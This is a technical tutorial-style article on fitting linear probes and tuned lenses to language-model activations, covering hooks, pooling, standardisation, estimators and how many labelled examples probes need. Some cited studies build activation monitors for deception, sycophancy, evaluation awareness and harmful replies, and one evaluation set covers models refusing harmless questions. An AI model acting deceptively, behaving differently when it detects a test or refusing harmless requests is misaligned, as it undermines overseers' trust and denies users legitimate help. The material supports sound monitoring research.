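# Training linear probes and tuned lenses on the layers of language models: procedure, data and compute

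## Linear probes, lenses and the residual stream

A linear probe is a small affine map (a matrix and a bias) that estimates some quantity from a neural network's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Researchers train the probe and keep the network's weights fixed. On a language model, the quantity may be a property of the text, such as whether an email is spam, or the model's own guess at the next word. A concept probe learns one property of the text from labelled examples. A tuned lens learns to turn the activations of an intermediate layer into the prediction the model makes at its last layer, and it needs no labels.

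### From tokens to the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of V items. An embedding matrix replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width and is much smaller than V. A stack of layers changes this vector step by step, and the model then outputs V probabilities at each position, one for each token that might come next.

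*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) lists a width of 4,096 and 32 layers for Llama 3 8B, and a width of 16,384 and 126 layers for the largest model in the family. It rounds the vocabulary to 128,000 tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact size as 128,256.

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

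hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector that enters layer l and Fₗ(hₗ) is the layer's update. The update comes from two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) then works on each position separately. Because of attention, the vector at the last word of an email can carry information about the whole email, which is what makes it worth probing.

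*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After 20 layers of Llama 3 8B, for instance, the stream at each position is a sum of 21 vectors, each 4,096 numbers long.

This additive structure helps to explain why a linear map can work. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may pick up something that layer 5 computed. Apart from an initial rescaling step, each layer also reads the stream through linear projections, so a linear probe has much the same access to it as the next layer has. Elhage and colleagues add that the stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour.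 There is therefore no general reason to expect a single coordinate to represent "spam", and a probe takes a weighted sum over all d coordinates.

After the last layer the model applies a final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix U with V rows and d columns. The product is a list of V scores, or logits. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which turns them into probabilities:

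p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Researchers can take activations from many places in a language model, and they call the chosen place a hookpoint. The usual hookpoint is the residual stream at a layer's output, though Pettyjohn and colleagues also attach lenses to the outputs of attention and MLP components.

### An affine readout of a frozen model

The probe is one line of algebra:

y = Wh + b

Here h is the activation vector at the hookpoint, W is a matrix with one row per output, and b holds one bias per output. A yes-or-no concept needs only one output, so W is a single row of d weights. In a toy model with d = 3, suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.5, 1, 2) and the bias is −0.5. The score y is then 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ), converts to a probability of about 0.62.

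Training changes only W and b. The language model's weights stay frozen because the software blocks the training signal from reaching them. If the signal did reach them, the model's layers would shift to make the property easier to extract, and the probe's score would measure an altered model instead of the one under study. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many points of a network at once.

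Freezing also makes a concept probe easy to fit. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives the correct label. With h fixed, minimising this loss over W and b is a convex problem, so, as Alain and Bengio point out, local minima are not an issue. A tuned lens lacks this guarantee because the output of its trained map passes through the model's final normalisation, which is not linear.

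### Labels or the model's own prediction

Concept probes and lenses differ in the target that y is trained to match. For a concept probe, the target is a label from outside the model. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in source code, describes the common arrangement, in which a probe after each layer is trained to predict a simple characteristic of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. A program can count lines, so those labels take almost no work to produce. Labels for whether an email is spam come from a human annotator, or from another model that writes or grades synthetic examples.

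The usual score for a yes-or-no concept probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a spam probe gives three spam emails scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two genuine emails scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The spam email scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a spam and a genuine email (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

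The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it, and computing it doesn't require a threshold. It also doesn't depend on how rare the positives are, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 can still raise mostly false alarms in a mailbox with very little spam.

A lens is trained to match the probability distribution that the model itself produces at its last layer, for the same text and position, so nobody has to label the data. One trained lens can also serve many later analyses, as Pettyjohn and colleagues note, whereas every new concept needs its own labels and probe. Belrose and colleagues also favor this target because training a probe on the true answers rewards it for using any information that helps, including information that the model has not learned to use, while a lens is rewarded only for agreeing with the model.

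Agreement here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a model distribution P and a lens distribution Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum running over all V vocabulary items. Take a vocabulary of two items. The model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the lens gives 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two distributions were equal. It grows quickly when the lens gives little probability to an item that the model favours: with lens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 the value is about 3.8.

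The order of the arguments also matters. Swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so the quantity is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Lens training puts the model's distribution first. Some papers use natural logarithms and report the result in nats, while others use base-2 logarithms and report bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 0.37 nats above is 0.53 bits.

### From layer classifiers to the tuned lens

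Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to the features at each layer of image-classification networks to predict the classes the network was trained to recognise. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, the probes' validation error fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% after the last block, with one tiny increase along the way.

Alain and Bengio argue that layers put information about the image into a form that a linear classifier can use, although they cannot add information that their input did not already contain. A probe measures how usable the information has become. Their paper also gives an early reason not to read too much into a good probe score. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%.

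Their method carries over to labels of any kind, as they observed, and modern concept probes are the result. Lenses began with a blog post. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which asks what happens if one applies GPT-2's output step to the wrong layer. The version of GPT-2 in the post has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257. Its unembedding expects a vector from layer 48, but a vector from layer 12 or 33 has the same width, so the multiplication goes through. In the notation used above, the logit lens is

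softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

with nothing trained.

The output often made sense. The earliest layers tended to produce nonsense or a word of the right grammatical type, the middle layers produced a fair guess, and the later layers refined it. After the words "model with 175", for example, the intermediate guess was "million", and the final layers predicted a comma (the text continued with "billion"). Some predictions appeared very late. In a passage that repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", that word became the top guess only in the last few layers, even though it had already appeared in the input.

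The logit lens works, according to nostalgebraist, because each layer only adds to its input and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinate system from layer to layer. Nothing enforces this, as nostalgebraist points out in the same post. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out exactly the same computation, but the logit lens would then produce gibberish.

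Real models do something milder along these lines, and on several later model families the logit lens gave poor results. The documentation of *Tuned Lens*, the software that goes with Belrose and colleagues' paper, speaks of representations that may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. Their remedy was to train a correction for each layer:

softmax(U · norm(Ahₗ + b))

The matrix A is d × d, and b has d entries. Together they form the translator, which maps the vector from the coordinates of layer l to those of the final layer. The normalisation and U are the model's own and stay frozen. If A is the identity matrix and b is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

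### Parameter counts, examples and tokens

Belrose and colleagues could have followed Alain and Bengio more closely by training a new output matrix for every layer. The table gives the number of parameters, including biases, for each option in Llama 3 8B, calculated from d = 4,096, V = 128,256 and 32 layers.

| Trained map | Size of the matrix | Parameters at one layer | Parameters at 32 layers |
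|---|---|---|---|
| Binary concept probe | 1 × d | 4,097 | 131,104 |
| Translator of a tuned lens | d × d | 16,781,312 | 537,001,984 |
| New unembedding | V × d | 525,464,832 | 16,814,874,624 |

A full set of translators has 537 million parameters, which agrees with the count that Pettyjohn and colleagues report for this model. A full set of new unembeddings would have about twice as many parameters as the language model. Belrose and colleagues also found that a new unembedding needs considerably more training steps and larger batches than a translator, and often predicts worse.

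Attention Lens trains a decoder for each attention head that maps the head's output directly to the vocabulary. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, Pettyjohn and colleagues put the decoders' total at about 5.6 billion parameters.

In image networks, by contrast, the input to a probe can be enormous. Alain and Bengio had to reduce the number of features fed to the probe in the early layers of one network, where a single probe would have taken up gigabytes. A language model's residual stream has the same moderate width at every layer, so a binary concept probe is tiny at any of them.

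A translator has exactly d times as many parameters as a binary concept probe, here 4,096 times, which is why the literature measures probe data in examples and translator data in tokens. A set of 1,000 emails of 300 tokens each gives a spam probe 1,000 examples, however long the emails are, and each label supplies at most one bit of information for fitting about four thousand parameters. When labels apply to single words, as with parts of speech, each labelled word counts as an example.

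For a lens, the same emails provide 300,000 tokens, and the model's output at each one is a training target of 128,256 probabilities. The lens has about 17 million parameters per layer, so it needs far more of these targets, but getting them requires only more text, while the spam probe needs a new label for every email added.

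## Fitting a concept probe at one layer

To fit a concept probe, a researcher runs the frozen model over a set of labelled texts, records the residual stream at one hookpoint and reduces each text to a single vector or score. The researcher usually puts the vectors on a common scale before using an estimator to find the weights w and the bias b. The probe then scores texts that were not used to fit it.

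### Recording activations

Deep-learning libraries let a user attach a function, called a hook, to a layer. The hook runs each time the layer produces its output and copies that output to memory. *Linear Probing*, a tutorial for the Python library tdhook, covers the whole procedure in about a page of code. It loads GPT-2, tokenises 110 film reviews, attaches hooks at three depths, fits a probe at each hook on 100 of the reviews and tests it on the other ten. The tutorial hooks the MLP components, but one would hook the whole layer to read the residual stream.

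The model has to process each text only once, because a researcher can save the vectors and reuse them to refit the probe under other settings.

Normalisation rescales every vector, so a probe fitted to activations taken before it will not give valid scores on activations taken after it, or vice versa. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains probes to flag conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. It reads the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 31 of 80, before the layer normalisation.

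Some token positions should be excluded. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) pools only over the real positions and, where a softmax sets the weights, gives padding a score of minus infinity so its weight is zero. Chat templates also add marker tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) removed these markers from its high-stakes training data. They made up 53% of the tokens there, were identical in both classes and diluted the signal.

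A worse problem arises when the text contains the label. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, both versions of each pair contain the same factual statement from the assistant, but the system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. A probe given the system prompt's activations could rely on the word "deceptive" alone. They therefore give the probe only the activations from the statement, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in their example. Attention carries information from the system prompt into those seven positions, so their activations differ between the two versions even though the words are the same.

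### Reducing a text to one score

A text of T tokens gives T vectors, h₁ to h_T, but a yes-or-no probe must give one score for the whole text. The table uses the formulas in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, without the bias term. The last column applies them to a made-up text of four tokens whose individual scores w · hₜ are 0, 4, 1 and −1.

| Pooling | Score of the text | Example |
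|---|---|---|
| Last token | w · h_T | −1 |
| Mean | average of w · hₜ over all tokens | 1 |
| Maximum | largest w · hₜ | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average over any window of k tokens | 2.5 (k = 2) |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ aₜ (w · hₜ), with a = softmax(w · hₜ / φ) | 3.76 (φ = 1) |
| Learned attention | Σ aₜ (w · hₜ), with a = softmax(q · hₜ) | depends on q |

The softmax-weighted mean approaches the maximum row when the temperature φ is very small and the plain mean row when φ is very large. Learned attention adds a second trained vector q, so a token's weight is no longer determined by its score.

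A mean-pooled linear probe gives the same score whether the token vectors are averaged and then scored, or each token is scored and the scores are averaged. A researcher can therefore train on one averaged vector per email and still display a score for every word. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled linear probe as the average of the token scores.

The order does matter for the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, so the resulting vector may not match any token's vector. The formula in the table takes the largest score instead. With softmax or attention pooling, the token weights depend on the parameters being trained, so fitting the probe requires the vectors of all tokens and a gradient-based optimizer, and the result can vary with the random starting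 point. Bajwa and Poesio trained their attention probe with three random seeds and averaged the scores.

The best pooling method depends on where in the text the evidence is. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For high-stakes conversations, where the signal is spread throughout, mean pooling with logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 on data unlike the training set, while both last-token probes reached about 0.69. For sycophancy, a last-token probe came first with 0.879 and the two mean-pooled probes came last. The replies in that dataset share a template, and a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mostly in its final word, which mean pooling dilutes with the template.

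Results for maximum pooling are mixed too. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, it worked best for text about social and governance matters, while the last token worked best for environmental text. The paper also notes that the maximum is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the last token worked better than the maximum for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tested. A single fraudulent sentence can be enough to identify a message as spam, so it would make sense to try the maximum or softmax alongside the mean for that concept.

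### Standardising with training statistics

Coordinates of the residual stream can differ greatly in scale. Standardisation, or z-scoring, replaces each coordinate hⱼ by

zⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / σⱼ

where mⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over the training texts. The same mⱼ and σⱼ apply to the development set, the test set and every later email. If the test emails helped to set them, information from the test set would leak into the fit. A working spam filter also sees emails one at a time and has no test set to average over.

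Standardisation adds no computation when the probe is used. If training gives weights vⱼ and bias c on the standardised coordinates, then weights wⱼ = vⱼ/σⱼ and bias b = c − Σ vⱼmⱼ/σⱼ give identical scores on raw activations.

One reason to standardise activations is that the effect of a weight penalty depends on their scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A probe on raw activations needs far larger weights for Llama than for Gemma to produce the same range of scores, so a penalty that strongly constrains the Llama probe could have almost no effect on the Gemma probe.

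A few coordinates with very large variance can also ruin a fit within a single model. Suppose coordinate A is unrelated to spam and has a standard deviation of 100, while coordinate B has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 higher in spam. With 50 emails in each class, the two classes' sample means of A will typically differ by about 100 · √(1/50 + 1/50) = 20 by chance. The difference of class means is then roughly (20, 1), so A dominates the score and the AUROC on new emails is about 0.5. After standardisation, the same chance difference is 0.2, the direction is (0.2, 1), and the AUROC (for normally distributed coordinates) is 0.756, close to the 0.760 that B alone would give.

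Logistic regression has a different problem. A weight on B has to be 100 times as large as a weight on A to move the score by the same amount, so its squared penalty is 10,000 times as large. The penalty therefore suppresses B, the useful coordinate, but does little to stop the probe from fitting chance patterns in A. Gradient descent also learns the weight on B slowly, because a step small enough to be stable along A hardly changes it.

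### Logistic regression and class weights

L2-regularised logistic regression is the usual choice for a probe that only has to detect something. With labels yᵢ of 1 or 0 and pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · hᵢ + b))), it minimises

−(1/n) Σ cᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

over the n training examples. The class weights cᵢ are all 1 in the plain version. The model assumes that the log-odds of the label, log(p / (1 − p)), are a linear function of h. It makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed within each class.

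The strength of the penalty has no standard notation. In scikit-learn, the setting C multiplies the summed loss and the penalty is ½‖w‖², so C corresponds to λ = 1/(2Cn) in the formula above. With 1,000 examples, C = 1 gives λ = 0.0005. A reported value, such as the λ = 10 that Bajwa and Poesio apply to standardised activations, is of little use without the formula it belongs to.

Class weights matter when one label is rare, because without them a probe could reach a low loss by giving every example a low probability of having that label. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on sets with 1,750 genuine emails and as few as one spam email. They used scikit-learn's "balanced" option, which gives each example the weight n / (2 · number of examples in its class), where n is the size of the training set. With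 10 spam emails and 1,750 genuine ones, a spam email gets a weight of 88 and a genuine one about 0.5, so each class has a total weight of 880.

The alternative to weighting the loss is to sample examples from the rare class more often during training. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that the weighted loss worked better for their linear probes.

Balancing also changes the probe's probabilities, which now apply to a population in which half of all emails are spam. If the proportions in the training set were the true ones, adding log(10/1,750), or about −5.2, to the score y would correct for this. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, because it shifts every score equally.

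### Difference of means and whitening

The simplest estimator needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of each class, μ₁ for spam and μ₀ for genuine email, and uses their difference as the weights:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Some papers call this a mass-mean probe. Class weights don't affect it, since each mean uses only its own class. This method gives a direction w but no bias b. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps w fixed and fits only b by logistic regression, which gives usable probabilities.

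In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between a test and real use. They computed a mean-difference probe for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in total. A prompt's score is the dot product of each token's activation with the normalised direction, averaged over the tokens. They chose the threshold directly, by maximising Youden's J on one dataset, and kept it for all the others. Youden's J is the share of positives classified correctly plus the share of negatives classified correctly, minus 1.

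The difference of means ignores how the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this into account. It assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution and that both have the same covariance matrix S, a d × d table of how the coordinates vary together. The log-density of class k at h is then, up to a constant,

−½ (h − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Subtracting the expression for genuine email from the one for spam gives the log-odds, apart from a constant for how common spam is. The term hᵀS⁻¹h appears in both with the same S and cancels, as in the derivation in *Classic machine learning methods* (2023), so what remains is linear in h. Its weights are

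w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

In practice, S is the pooled within-class covariance, which is the covariance of the training vectors after subtracting each vector's class mean.

Using the inverse covariance amounts to whitening the activations, which *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) describes as a linear transformation that removes the correlations between variables and brings each variance to 1. Multiplying the activations by S^(−1/2) does this. The plain difference of means is then the right direction, and converting it back to the original coordinates gives S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the two estimators give the same direction if the classes already have equal, spherical covariances, with the same variance in every direction and no correlations.

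### A two-dimensional example

Take d = 2, with genuine emails centred on (0, 0) and spam centred on (2, 1). Within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so

S = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and S⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

The difference of means is (2, 1). The whitened direction is S⁻¹(2, 1) = (1.2, −0.6)/0.36, which is proportional to (2, −1). The second coordinate has a negative weight even though it is higher in spam on average. The two coordinates rise and fall together within each class, so the second serves mostly as a measure of the ordinary variation in the first, and subtracting it removes that variation.

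The two probes can classify the same email differently. With the threshold halfway between the class means, at (1, 0.5), an email at (1, 2) scores 2 · 0 + 1 · 1.5 = 1.5 on the difference of means and counts as spam. On the whitened probe's direction, (2, −1), it scores −1.5 and counts as genuine. Under the Gaussian assumption, the whitened probe is right, because a genuine email is about 12 times as likely as spam to land at that point.

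Over all emails, the difference of means separates the class averages by 5 units, with a within-class standard deviation of √8.2, or 2.86. The whitened direction separates them by only 3 units but has a standard deviation of √1.8, or 1.34. Their AUROCs are 0.89 and 0.94. Standardisation would not have helped because both coordinates already have unit variance.

### Regularising the covariance

For d = 4,096, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 1,000 labelled emails cannot determine them. The estimate has rank 998 at most. At least 3,098 directions then appear to have no within-class variance at all, and S has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix I:

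w = (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A very large λ gives the difference of means, and reducing λ gives more weight to the estimated covariance. Expressing λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, makes settings comparable between models. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 1, and λ = τ gives a direction proportional to (8, 1) with an AUROC of 0.91, between the other two.

The difference was much larger on real activations. Sadeghi and Becker computed the whole family for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. In all six combinations of concept and model, detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

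Bajwa and Poesio tested on data less similar to the training data and found smaller gaps between estimators. On their high-stakes test set, logistic regression with mean pooling scored 0.774 and the difference of means scored 0.737. On two deception test sets combined, the best logistic probe scored 0.722 and the best difference of means 0.696. For sycophancy, a difference of means scored highest. The studies used different concepts, so their results do not conflict directly. But Sadeghi and Becker's held-out texts came from the same datasets as their training texts, and part of the advantage of a fitted covariance may be specific to the dataset used to estimate it.

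The choice changes if the direction will also be used for steering, where it is added to the residual stream to alter the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

### Numerical targets

Some properties are quantities, such as the length of a text or the probability that the model assigns to it. Ridge regression replaces the cross-entropy loss by a squared error and keeps the penalty:

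Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

With centred data, the solution has the closed form w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the activation vectors and y holds the targets. The fit works best when the target is roughly linear in h and has no extreme outliers, because squaring gives large errors a very large influence.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used it to predict the average log-probability per token that a model had assigned to the text so far. Across six models, R² (the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for) was 0.55 to 0.73 for probes on every token and 0.51 to 0.68 for probes on the last token only.

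Ridge regression also works on yes-or-no labels. Coding them as 1 and 0 gives the same direction, up to scale, as Sadeghi and Becker's formula with a matching λ, because the total covariance differs from the within-class covariance only by a multiple of (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ. Ordinary regression software can therefore compute a regularised LDA probe.

| Estimator | Assumption | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
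| L2 logistic regression | log-odds linear in h | detection, with a development set for tuning λ |
| Difference of means | best if classes are equal and spherical | very few examples, quick comparison of many layers, steering |
| Regularised LDA | Gaussian classes with a shared covariance | detection in closed form, with enough data to estimate the main correlations |
| Ridge regression | target linear in h | numerical targets |

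### Why training accuracy is no evidence

In the tdhook tutorial, the probes at all three depths classify the 100 training reviews perfectly, as one would expect from geometry, whatever the activations contain. On the ten test reviews, their accuracies are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Ten reviews are too few for a precise measurement (the standard error is about 0.16), but these accuracies are what one would expect from guessing.

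A probe has d + 1 free parameters, the d weights and the bias. Suppose we give each of n training points an arbitrary label of +1 or −1 and require w · hᵢ + b to equal the label at every point. This gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. They always have a solution if n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. For example, if three points in the plane are not on one line, a straight line can separate them under any of the eight possible labellings.

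Perfect separation remains likely well beyond that point. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that for n points in general position, the share of all labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

2^(−(n−1)) · Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d

This equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. For four points in the plane it is 7/8, since a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. It is exactly one half at n = 2d + 2 and slightly more at n = 2d.

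In high dimensions, the transition is sharp. For d = 4,096, random labels are certain to be separable up to 4,097 examples. By a normal approximation, the probability that they are separable is still about 98% at 8,000 examples, but only about 1% at 8,400. A spam probe trained on 1,000 emails could therefore fit them perfectly even if the labels were shuffled.

Unregularised logistic regression also has no solution when the data is separable. Once a hyperplane separates the classes, doubling its weights moves every predicted probability closer to its label and lowers the loss, so the weights grow for as long as the optimizer runs. The penalty stops this growth and makes w unique. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of w approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes.

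If S is singular and λ goes to zero, the LDA direction w keeps only the part of μ₁ − μ₀ that lies outside all the within-class variation in the training set. All the spam emails in that set then get one score and all the genuine emails get another. This perfect separation doesn't show how well the probe will classify new emails.

Regularisation helps select a better hyperplane from the many that fit the training data, but training accuracy still does not measure whether the probe has learned the concept. Testing that requires texts outside the training set, and choosing λ or the layer also requires a separate development set.

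### Two sets of settings from 2026

Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to test whether language models represent grammaticality separately from how probable a sentence is. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text in the Penn Treebank and from Project Gutenberg books. They made an ungrammatical version of each sentence by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words, and dropped sentences too short for the operation. They checked 5,000 of the altered sentences with Claude Opus 4.6, which rated about 94% unacceptable.

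Their probe reads the residual stream at the last token, which is usually a punctuation mark. They split the data 80/20 into training and development sets and z-scored both with the training set's means and standard deviations. At every layer they tried eight penalty strengths, doubling from 0.25 to 32, and kept the layer and penalty with the best development AUROC. They fit the probes on a GPU with SnapML, using an intercept and a limit of 1,000 iterations.

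Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B had up to 80,000 training sentences for 4,096 dimensions, or almost 20 per dimension, which is far above the range where a linear probe can fit any labelling. The more convincing evidence is that the probe worked on human-labelled sentences it had not been trained on. On CoLA, which has about 10,700 sentences labelled for acceptability, its AUROC was about 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the model's log-probability per token.

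Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on far less data, using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The probes detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. A linear map scores each token, and a softmax-weighted mean combines these into a score for the conversation. The softmax makes that score nonlinear in the weights, so the loss is no longer convex as it is in ordinary logistic regression, and he trains with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

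| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Checkervarty |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
| Layer | best on the development set (11 for Llama-3.1-8B) | 32 |
| Training examples | up to 80,000 sentences | 10 to 590 conversations of at most 1,024 tokens |
| Pooling | last token | softmax-weighted mean of token scores |
| Optimisation | SnapML, up to 1,000 iterations | Adam, learning rate 0.005, up to 200 epochs |
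| Batch | not applicable | 16, with 4 accumulation steps |
| Regularisation | L2 penalty from 0.25 to 32 | weight decay of 0.001 and early stopping |

With accumulation, the optimizer adds up the gradients of four batches before it changes the weights, so each update uses 64 conversations. An epoch, which is one pass through the 590 training conversations, takes nine or ten updates, so a full run of 200 epochs would take about 2,000 updates (calculated from the settings above). Most runs need not get that far, because training stops once the score on the development set no longer improves.

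Even 590 conversations are far fewer than the model's width, so the probe could probably fit its training labels perfectly if trained for long enough. Weight decay counters this by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each update, and early stopping ends training before the weights fit the peculiarities of individual conversations. The development set that decides when to stop also needs labels. Checkervarty's development sets contained between 290 and 1,908 conversations, depending on the concept. Two of the three were smaller than his largest training set, but all were much larger than his smallest.

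## How many labelled examples a concept probe needs

A few dozen labelled examples are sometimes enough to train a useful probe, even though a probe on a model of width 4,096 can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples. Checkervarty trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations on Gemma-3-27B-IT, whose residual stream has 5,376 coordinates. The probes' average AUROC was 0.80 with 10 synthetic training examples and 0.92 with 80. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed far more examples, reaching 0.71 with 80 and 0.84 with 590.

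### Why a few dozen can be enough

The number depends on how far apart the classes lie and on how many directions the ordinary variation between texts fills. Suppose the average spam email and the average genuine email are δ standard deviations apart, and emails within each class vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, in D directions. The probe is a difference of means fitted to n emails per class. Its estimate of the difference has an error of variance 2/n in each direction, so the errors add about 2D/n to the squared length of w. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC on new emails is roughly

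Φ( δ² / √(2δ² + 4D/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives values calculated for δ = 4.

| Directions with variation | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 4,096 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| D = 100 | 0.93 | 0.97 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The width d affects the number of examples needed only through D. Coordinates of the residual stream are correlated, so most of its variation tends to lie in far fewer than d directions. Concepts that the model represents clearly also have a larger δ.

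Regularisation helps as well. Any part of w perpendicular to every training vector adds to an L2 penalty without changing any training score, so the best w is a weighted sum of the training vectors. With 20 emails, fitting the probe means choosing 20 coefficients and a bias, whatever the width. That is still enough to fit 20 arbitrary labels, but a strong penalty discourages such a fit. With balanced classes, a strong penalty also pulls w towards the difference of means, which averages out the peculiarities of individual emails. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that C = 0.001 worked best for probes on raw activations, a penalty 1,000 times as strong as scikit-learn's default.

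### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty's study is the most detailed measurement of how much data a probe needs. It covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could plausibly injure a person, and whether a reply does what the user asked. He tested the probes on fourteen evaluation sets containing 6,462 conversations. The four high-stakes sets contain chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and tool-calling traces. Each of the six instruction sets covers one type of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering an earlier question again. All the instruction examples and most of the harmful-reply examples come in pairs that share the user's message, so a probe that detects only the topic would score at chance on these pairs.

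Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt gave them the definition of the concept and an example, and a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty fitted probes on 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws for most sample sizes. The table shows the AUROC under detailed prompts, averaged over the four generators using his figures for each. The half-gain sizes in the last column come from fitted curves.

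| Concept | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 | Saturation point | Median half-gain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 110–170 | 22 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 110–350 | 22 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 350 or more | 164 |

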